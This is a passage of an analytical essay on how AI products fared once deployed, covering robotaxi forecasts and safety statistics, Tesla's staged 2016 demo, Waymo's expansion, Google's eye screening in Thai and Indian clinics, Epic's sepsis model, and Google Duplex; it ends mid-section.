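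Brooks did well with his 2018 list, but most of his entries say only that something will *not* happen before a certain year, so a long delay can never count against him. He did name years, though, when others were naming much earlier ones. He gave 2022 (2021 in a later copy of the list) as the earliest date for a restricted driverless taxi service in a major city, and Christiano also thought Phoenix might first meet the standard for his bet in 2022. Another of Brooks's entries looks too pessimistic. He wrote that no major city would have a service with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area, but Waymo's passengers already choose their own destinations. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still leaves that entry open, on the grounds that cars with remote helpers are not what the industry promised.

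Christiano's second forecast is more impressive because it could have been too early or too late. In a comment under the post, he gave a median of two and a half years, which pointed to early 2026. Luck probably played a part, since he said he knew nothing beyond public announcements and changed the figure by half a year within a minute of posting. His task was also easier than that of forecasters in 2016, who had to guess when a working service would exist. By 2023 driverless cars were already carrying the public in Phoenix, so he only had to guess how fast such a service would spread.

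### How Tesla made its 2016 video

The best record of how a company produced one of these demonstrations comes from a lawsuit. In 2016 Tesla published a film of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto and then parking. Musk announced on Twitter that "Tesla drives itself". Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, described the preparations in a July 2022 deposition, and Reuters obtained the transcript (Claims Journal, 2023). He said that Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions and that drivers had to take over during test runs. He also said that a test car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show the car parking with nobody in it.

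Fortune (2023) points out that neither the film nor Musk mentioned any of this. Elluswamy testified that the film was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system," not to show what customers could get in 2016.

That is a fair description of what the car could do, since it did make the trip. But viewers could not know how many attempts it had taken. A car that completes a route one time in ten has a 90% chance of at least one clean run in 22 attempts, and a film of that run would look the same as one of a car that succeeds nine times in ten.

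The map was arguably a bigger problem than the retakes. A company can easily map one route in detail, but Tesla was selling cars to people who would drive anywhere, and Shladover describes its approach as avoiding precision mapping altogether. The demonstration therefore relied on a map that the product would not have. Even a viewer who knew the car's exact success rate on that route would have had little idea how it would perform on another.

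### Why a perfect drive says so little about safety

Even if the film had been honest, and every car had driven that well every time anyone watched, this wouldn't have shown that the cars were safe enough, because the accidents that matter most are extremely rare per mile.

In a 2016 report for RAND, a research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call this rate r, and suppose that fatal accidents happen independently. The chance that a fleet with this death rate gets through n miles without a death is

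(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

To have 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough for this chance to fall to 5%. Then rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

n ≈ 3/r = 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure in its account of the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

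Even a good fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After a single death, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. These figures also assume that the software stays the same, but developers change it constantly, which makes the earlier miles a less certain guide to the current system.

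The benchmark is debatable. Driverless Future, a website on the subject, argues that researchers should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash may kill several people. By its figures, that would raise the requirement to about 300 million miles. The choice of which roads to compare with matters more, and it comes up again with Waymo's results.

A person who drives for an hour at 30 miles an hour has about a one in three million chance of being in a fatal accident. If the software were a thousand times more deadly, the chance would be about one in three thousand, and 99.97% of such drives would still end without a fatal accident. By the same rule of 3/n, thirty miles without a failure can rule out only failure rates above one every ten miles. Karpathy's flawless hour was therefore good evidence that the car didn't make a serious mistake every few minutes, which was a real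 achievement in 2014. He could not tell from it whether the car was a hundred times safer or a hundred times more dangerous than a human driver.

Injuries are much more frequent than deaths, so they can show how self-driving cars compare with human drivers after fewer miles. Driverless Future puts the human rate at 56 injury crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 5.4 million miles without an injury crash would be enough, though that distance was still out of reach in 2016.

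In the meantime, many reporters and investors judged the cars by their disengagements, the occasions when a test car's human driver takes over or the system hands back control. California made companies with test permits report these every year, so the numbers were public and easy to rank. They were a poor substitute for crash data. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the testing more dangerous. Each company also had to decide which takeovers were serious enough to report. Above all, nobody knew how many takeovers had prevented a crash, so a fleet's record of 10,000 miles between takeovers could not be compared with human drivers' record of about 92 million miles between deaths.

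The counts were of some use when failures were frequent. Brooks mocked a goal of one failure every 13 miles, and a car that can't go further than that without help is plainly not ready. The counts stop being useful once the obvious mistakes are gone, which is about when a company has to decide whether to remove the driver.

### Three companies that gave up

Uber had hoped that self-driving cars would make its business profitable. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. In December 2020 the company gave its self-driving division and $400 million in cash to Aurora, another developer, and received shares in Aurora. Brooks called this a sale for minus $400 million, which leaves out the shares. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the sale, and a similar one by Uber's competitor Lyft, to cost-cutting during the pandemic, when demand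 for rides had collapsed.

Argo AI, which was funded by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022. Ford had once expected to have cars in service in 2021. It now said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off, and that it would rather spend the money on systems that assist a human driver. Argo had cars running in several cities at the time, and its owners cited the long wait for a profit rather than a failure of the technology.

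Cruise got much further. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. The Cruise software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over, which would be sensible after most minor collisions. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

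This is a tail case, a situation so unusual that no one would think of testing for it. There are so many such situations that a fleet is bound to encounter some of them once it drives enough miles. An attentive human driver would have known that someone was under the car. The accident was only one reason Cruise's service ended. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not at first learned of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would take to expand and the growing competition.

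The owners attributed all three withdrawals to money and time. A wealthier or more patient owner might have continued, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, did. But an owner's patience depends partly on how much more reliable the cars need to become and, in Cruise's case, on whether regulators still trust the company, so the stated reasons may be true but incomplete.

### How Waymo got to a public service

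Waymo avoided the hardest version of the problem, which is to build a car that can drive anywhere a person could, in any ordinary conditions. Such a car would be at level 5, the top of the industry's standard scale of automation. Waymo's cars are at level 4, which means they drive without human supervision inside an operating domain, the set of places, conditions and tasks in which a system may work. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, on the programmer Jeff Atwood's blog, records his $10,000 bet with the game developer John Carmack that level 5 cars will not be on sale in major cities by 2030.

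Waymo limited its service much as a presenter picks a route and a sunny day that the car can handle. It decided which streets, speeds and weather to accept, and sold rides only within those limits. Its first area, in and around Chandler, Arizona, has wide roads and very little rain. A trip that is too difficult for the car doesn't count as a failure if the app never offers it. This makes a given level of reliability far easier to reach, but customers get less for their money, and each expansion of the area brings situations that are new to the cars.

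Detailed maps were the second part of the method. With the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights already mapped, a car's sensors mainly have to detect what is moving and what has changed. Tesla's film had also depended on such a map, but Waymo made one for every street on which it sold rides. Waymo has to repeat this work in each new place. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the company maps a city's streets, then tests there with specialist drivers at the wheel.

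Waymo then removed the drivers in stages. Its early Phoenix trial was limited to 400 approved riders. During 2019 some of the cars in Chandler began to carry passengers with nobody in the front seats, and in October 2020 the company opened the driverless service to the public, with a target of only 100 rides a week by the end of that year. Waymo could use the miles driven in each stage to judge the next, so it never had to go directly from a good demonstration to a citywide driverless service.

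### The people who help the cars

Brooks refused to count the 2020 service as driverless, because Waymo admitted that the cars had remote overseers and would not say how many cars each one watched. His 2026 post says that customer agents talk to passengers, other staff can give a car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. Karpathy also complains that the companies have moved the human driver "to somewhere where you can't see them", although he admits he doesn't know how Waymo's system works.

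Shladover distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a distance, from remote assistance, in which a person answers a question and the car keeps driving itself. A remote assistant may, for example, identify an object in the road or decide whether the car can cross a solid line to get round a lorry, but can't prevent a crash that is half a second away. The software therefore has to be reliable enough to handle emergencies by itself, and remote assistants mostly help cars that would otherwise stay stopped.

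*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is one stop every 206 miles, or about four for every hundred rides. If each stop took two minutes of a person's time, an average of two to three people would have been helping cars across the state at any moment. At ten minutes each, it would be about twelve. The published count may leave out help that doesn't involve a stop, and it certainly leaves out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars. But unless it is badly incomplete, the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars must be wrong.

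A support team large enough for average demand is far too small when hundreds of cars have the same difficulty at once. During a power cut across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights, and requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo served five major cities in 2025. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing the total to 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo still opens new places in stages, but now uses waiting lists instead of approved testers. In mid-October, *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could hail a car. Two weeks later, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles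 to its existing service areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

According to Hubbard's figures, California alone had about 357,000 rides a week in September, about 50% more than a year earlier. That is almost twelve doublings from 100 a week at the end of 2020, or roughly one every six months. Growth has slowed lately, and the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second.

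Part of the dip occurred because Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May 2026, after a number of safety incidents, and only began to put them back at the end of July. This was a small, brief retreat. A company that controls its operating domain can stop using one kind of road and keep the rest of its service running, an option that Uber and Argo never really had.

In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger on board, up from 41.1% in the second. Some of these miles are trips to pick up the next customer, but miles with no ride assigned also rose by half. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were getting ready for new areas, but says the data can't show which explanation is right. Empty miles need remote help at the same rate as full ones, so they add to Waymo's support costs without bringing in fares. Waymo's driving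 is reliable, but its taxi service is not yet efficient, and Karpathy argued in 2025 that making it economical would be "a slog".

The safety results are good. Over 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023, Waymo's own researchers counted 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers in the same cities. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 20 such crashes instead of about four, a difference too large to be chance. Hubbard's more recent data include every contact, however slight, and show 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California has published comparable numbers.

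By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no driver, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the calculation requires that nobody die. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The national death rate counts such accidents regardless of fault. At that rate one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, and telling three from one or two with any confidence takes a much longer distance.

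In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list, the safety engineer Philip Koopman warns against comparing a fleet that drives in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones, such as drunk drivers on rural roads at night. Waymo's researchers partly address this by using human crash rates from the same cities. Koopman's other objection, that people care about particular dangers as well as the total, is harder to answer with any average. A fleet can have few crashes and still do something that no one would accept from a human driver.

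Waymo's recalls are usually software updates that the company reports to the federal safety regulator. In 2024 it recalled its software after two cars in succession hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling at an odd angle, and again after a car hit a telephone pole. A 2025 recall concerned gates and chains across roads, and another later that year concerned cars that had driven past stopped school buses. The earlier recalls involved unusual situations of the kind that a wider service will always encounter. But stopping for a school bus is a basic rule that American learner drivers are taught, and Waymo's cars were breaking it after more than 100 million miles of largely successful driving.

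### Tesla's service

Tesla began robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with ten or twelve cars and an employee in each. In mid-2026 Brooks was still complaining that every Tesla robotaxi had a human in the front or in a car following behind, but Tesla's safety report counts miles without a monitor from 22 January. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars now appeared to be operating by themselves.

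Since then the service has grown quickly. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's total without a monitor in the car rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million in early September. In the week ending 18 October, the cars covered 438,000 such miles in Austin alone, and Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Lambert shows that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average in a single city. Nationally, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter, seven times as many.

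Texas registrations are more flattering. On 17 November Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in the state and Waymo had 1,321, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). But a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. About half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla had registered 200 of those in one day. The same report gives better evidence of progress in Dallas, where Tesla's Model Y cars had been running at all hours without a monitor in the driver's seat since 11 November.

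On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included miles with an employee on board. The Cybercab was in service in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to launch it in Miami on 10 December. Kothari puts the whole fleet at just over 1,300 vehicles, about 0.13% of the million Musk had promised for 2020. Tesla also says it may sell Cybercabs to private customers by the end of the year, although Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would have no way to use them.

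Shladover had argued that Tesla's approach, which uses cameras and no precision maps, seemed to rule out safe and reliable driving. Karpathy thinks it is the more scalable approach. Tesla's cars now run without anyone inside, which counts against Shladover's stronger claim, but Tesla too has had to accept limited service areas and years of supervised rides. Ten million miles, even if all of them were unsupervised, would be enough to learn something about injuries but almost nothing about deaths, since human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

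### How long it took

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, roughly six years after Karpathy's perfect ride, and took another six to reach 14 cities. Tesla published its film in 2016 and removed the employees from its cars at some point between January and August 2026, so it took nearly ten years just to start driverless service. Waymo's public launch came 13 years after the Urban Challenge of 2007 and 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck of 1986. Uber and Argo stopped before they had a driverless service for the public, so an average over only the companies that succeeded would understate the wait.

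The end point of self-driving is also debatable. Karpathy insists that it hasn't been reached, because he defines it as the point when people no longer need a driving licence. Waymo's cars drive 3.9 million miles a week, about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

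## Eye screening in Thailand and sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Waymo had to drive its cars for millions of miles to learn how safe they were. Researchers can check medical software much sooner, because they can compare its output with a specialist's diagnosis or with what the patient turned out to have. They tested two well-known systems this way before and after the software reached ordinary clinics. Google's software for diabetic eye disease was about as accurate on photographs taken in Thai clinics as it had been on stored ones, but it rejected many of the clinics' photographs without giving a reading. Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse in independent tests than in Epic's own.

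### Google's results on stored photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if not treated in time. It shows up in photographs of the eye, so screening mainly requires a camera and someone who can interpret the pictures. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 1,500 eye doctors, half of them in Bangkok. Its national programme, which began in 2013, aimed to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients but had never reached 50% in a year.

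Google trained its software on more than 130,000 retinal photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme. The software flagged 97% of diseased eyes for referral (its sensitivity), compared with 74% for the nurses, technicians and doctors who normally graded the pictures. It correctly cleared 96% of the other eyes (its specificity), compared with 98% for the human graders.

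A panel of retina specialists set the correct answers, but it mostly reviewed photographs on which the software and the graders disagreed. The Manipal study of Watson for Oncology had a similar weakness, but in this study the researchers estimated its effect. They had the panel also check 5% of the cases on which the software and the graders agreed, and calculated that a full review would have lowered the software's sensitivity from 97% to 86% and the graders' to 61%.

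The researchers also left out 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs, about 15%, because the software or the local grader had judged them too poor to read. They acknowledged that this might have inflated the software's results.

### Eleven clinics

A clinic can't leave out a patient whose photograph is blurred. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used the software in 11 Thai clinics. Emma Beede, who researched how people use Google's products, gave a shorter account in a company post, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). She wrote that the team visited the clinics regularly over eight months, interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients.

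Before the software arrived, nurses sent eye photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait ten weeks for an answer. The software was meant to give one in less than ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

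If the software rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they believed the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and they lost time retaking or editing them. The software also ran on remote servers, so the clinic had to send each picture over its internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

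None of these problems would have lowered the accuracy figure, because it doesn't count refusals or late answers as errors. When the software worked, nurses could confirm a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told the magazine about one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

### What happens when 21% get no reading

Suppose that 21% of photographs get no reading. The system then serves at most 79% of them, however accurate it is on the rest.

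If 100 patients who need treatment each have one photograph taken, and their photographs fail as often as everyone else's, the software can read 79 of them. At 97% sensitivity, it finds the disease in 77 patients and misses it in two. A perfect reader of the same 79 photographs would find only two more patients, while better lighting that made half of the failed photographs readable would let the software find about ten more. The other 21 patients are referred to a specialist, and if a third of them don't go, seven go untreated, compared with the two the software missed.

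Most of the burden falls on patients without the disease. Of 900 such patients, 189 would have to travel because their photographs failed, and only about 28 because of a false alarm.

The share of patients affected also differs from the share of photographs that fail, because failed photographs can be retaken and each patient has two eyes. If 21% of eyes remain unreadable after retakes, 21% of patients have at least one unreadable eye when both eyes always fail together, and about 38% do when the eyes fail independently.

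Google could let the software accept poorer images, but the software would probably make more mistakes. Its high accuracy depends partly on rejecting hard cases, much as Waymo's record depends partly on which trips the app offers. But Waymo's customers can usually take another taxi, while a Thai patient may have to travel a long way to see a specialist.

During the study, Beede's team stopped referring these patients automatically and had eye specialists review the rejected photographs with the patients' medical records to decide who needed to travel. This spared some patients a journey, but it took up the time of specialists, whose scarcity had been the reason for trying the software.

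### Later results from Thailand and India

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. This was probably the trial that Beede's team observed, so it is better evidence of the software's accuracy in those conditions than of whether Google later fixed the problems. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution detected 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. In an earlier study of stored Thai photographs, the software's sensitivity for such cases was 95.0% in one round of screening and 90.1% in the next. The software therefore lost little or no accuracy when it moved into the clinic.

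Altogether, 31.5% of the patients received a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a comment published with the study, called several expected benefits, such as better attendance at follow-up appointments, "implied but unproven". It also noted that slow connections, camera trouble and the lack of shared electronic records still had no validated solutions. Even a correct referral is of little use if no specialist is available to treat the patient.

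India provides the best evidence from routine use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a random sample of 4,537 patients, checked after the software had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Many of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and they kept only photographs on which all three expert graders reached agreement, which may have removed some hard ones. With those limits, the results are very good. The software caught 97.0% of the severe cases. It graded four too low, as moderate disease, but still referred those patients.

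The software still rejected 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the doctors. It rejected 947 photographs and they rejected 596, so the doctors could read at least 351 that the software rejected. Among patients over 60, 32.5% of photographs failed, compared with 14.9% for younger patients. Clinics could take up to three photographs of each eye and use drops to widen the pupils if all of them failed, so the share of patients left without a reading may have been lower than the share of photographs rejected. The software's strict standard is partly a safety choice. In the 2019 Thai study, when the software and a local grader disagreed about whether a photograph was readable, the expert panel sided with the software 71% of the time.

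Other eye-screening systems also have trouble with images they cannot grade. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, found rates of ungradable images from 3% to 24% in several studies. In another study, the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Published accuracy figures often leave out ungradable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies had excluded them from their results.

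There is now better evidence that instant results help patients. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), a news item from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a specialist appointment afterwards.

Google now licenses its model to companies in India and Thailand. They aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, though they still needed local regulatory approval when Google announced the plan. About 1 million of these screenings are for Thailand, according to Wang's *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025). That is 100,000 a year in a country with 6 million diabetic patients, less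 than 3% of the number needed to meet the 60% target. Thailand may also get AI screening through its health ministry and the drug company Bayer, which hope to reach 4 million people, according to Sanook's *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา* (2026).

Adoption has also been slow in the United States, where regulators approved the first such system, made by another company, in 2018. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients in which doctors had billed for only 3,440 AI eye screenings by 2023. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) lists payment and adoption among the main obstacles to this kind of screening.

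### What the Epic Sepsis Model predicts

Epic, whose records software replaced MD Anderson's old system, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model uses information already in the patient's record, so staff don't have to take a photograph or type in a case. Every 15 minutes, it gives each adult in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

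An alert is most useful if it arrives before staff notice the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

Researchers usually summarise such a model with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would have an AUC of 1. Google's eye software had reached 0.987 on the stored Thai photographs.

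Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent evaluations, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient without sepsis higher about one time in three. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent results, so performance varied by hospital from no better than chance to as good as Epic claimed.

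One of the critical evaluations came from the University of Michigan in 2021. Its lead author, Andrew Wong, later helped compare the model with its successor at four health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that the first version disappointed because it used antibiotics as a predictor, its developers had judged it against labels not based on clinical criteria, and what it had learned at some hospitals carried over poorly to others.

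### How a late warning can earn a good score

Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders as an input can have a high AUC without giving doctors any new information. A hypothetical model could give every patient a score of 0 until someone orders antibiotics, and 100 from then on. If 90% of patients with sepsis get antibiotics and 20% of the others do, a randomly chosen patient with sepsis outranks a randomly chosen patient without it 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and the two tie 26% of the time. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.85, which is higher than any Epic reported for its first version.

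Researchers try to prevent this by ignoring scores recorded after sepsis began. But the formal criteria for sepsis combine test results, cultures and treatment, and a patient may meet them hours after a doctor first suspects sepsis. A stricter test counts only the scores recorded before the doctor acted on that suspicion.

Dutta and colleagues ran this test on the second version of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They recorded its scores for 198,494 hospital visits without showing them to staff. The AUC was 0.89 overall, and it didn't fall when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. A measure of precision also rose, which suggests that the remaining patients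 were sicker and more likely to have sepsis, and this difference may explain some of the fall.

The choice of patients alone has a large effect on the AUC. In about two-thirds of the Massachusetts visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily give a low score to someone with a sprained ankle, and including such patients raises the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom an early warning would be most useful, the AUC was only 0.75.

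Even the definition of sepsis changes the AUC. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital shown a single AUC in a sales presentation would need to know all of these choices to interpret it.

### Epic's second version

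In 2022 Epic released a revised model that addressed some of the earlier criticisms. It can combine many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

This time the independent results agreed with the company's. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 visits to four health systems just after each had switched to the new version. They ran the old version in the background to compare the two on the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version was better at every site and every threshold.

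To compare the hospitals, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. On Epic's advice, they ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, so they had to leave out some patients who developed sepsis within that hour. These patients correspond to the Thai patients with unreadable photographs. The fourth column below includes them in the total, and the last column gives the number of alerts staff would have to check to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

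| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Share of all sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 30.1% | 42% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 15.4% | 51% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 9.8% | 54% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20.0% | 48% | 20% | 21 |

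MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Of every 1,000 patients there, about 18 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them along with 39 others. In Oregon, 64 in 1,000 developed it, and the model flagged 38 of them along with 112 others. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it doesn't show how much work false alarms create for staff.

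The number of false alarms also depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. If staff want to know who will develop sepsis within four hours, they would have to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. If any time during the stay counts, they need to check only four to eight. An alert can therefore be a reasonable basis for putting a patient on a watch list, but a poor reason to interrupt a doctor. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

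The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients before choosing a threshold, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so. A buyer could easily overlook this integration work because the software is already inside the records system.

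The good results may still be somewhat inflated. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had a culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ failure. If a doctor orders the culture and the drugs because of an alert, the alert helps create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. But the hospitals had all used the old model's alerts, so the comparison can't show what happens when a hospital first introduces alerts.

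None of these figures measure whether patients did better, and neither did the Watson concordance studies. The model gave its warnings a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital, before the first sign that staff had recognised the problem. That is long enough to matter, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths.

Hospitals have been slow to replace the old version. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

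## Shops, phone calls and drive-throughs: automation with people behind it

When Google's software couldn't read a photograph of an eye, the nurse knew because no result came back. Customers of other automated services often can't tell when the software fails. If it gets stuck while booking a table or adding up a shopping basket, somebody in a call centre can finish the job, and the customer sees only that it worked. People who review, correct or complete a system's work, whether or not the user knows about them, are a human backstop. With enough of them, a product can seem reliable long before its software is. Google's phone-calling assistant, Amazon's shops without tills and Presto's drive-through ordering all used such people, and the public learned how much they did only after reporters or regulators investigated.

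### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded phone calls to an audience of software developers. In one, a program called Duplex booked a hair appointment, and in the other it asked a restaurant for information. It said "um" or "mm-hmm" at the right moments, and the people who answered talked to it as they would to any other customer. According to Gizmodo Australia, Pichai presented the service as entirely automated.

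Axios, a news site, soon pointed out that neither business gave its name when it answered and that the calls had no background noise. Google would not say whether anyone had edited the recordings. Removing a name to protect a business would have been innocent. Even if Google changed nothing, it had chosen these two recordings from an unknown number of calls, so they were evidence of capability, as Tesla's film was.

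A month later, Google let reporters try Duplex in New York. Fortune (2018) praised the speech recognition and the voice, and reported that the complicated part was deciding what to say and when. Google had made this easier by training Duplex for only a few tasks, such as booking tables and haircuts. Scott Huffman, a vice president of engineering, said that a lot can happen in a conversation about a reservation, "but on the other hand not that many things".

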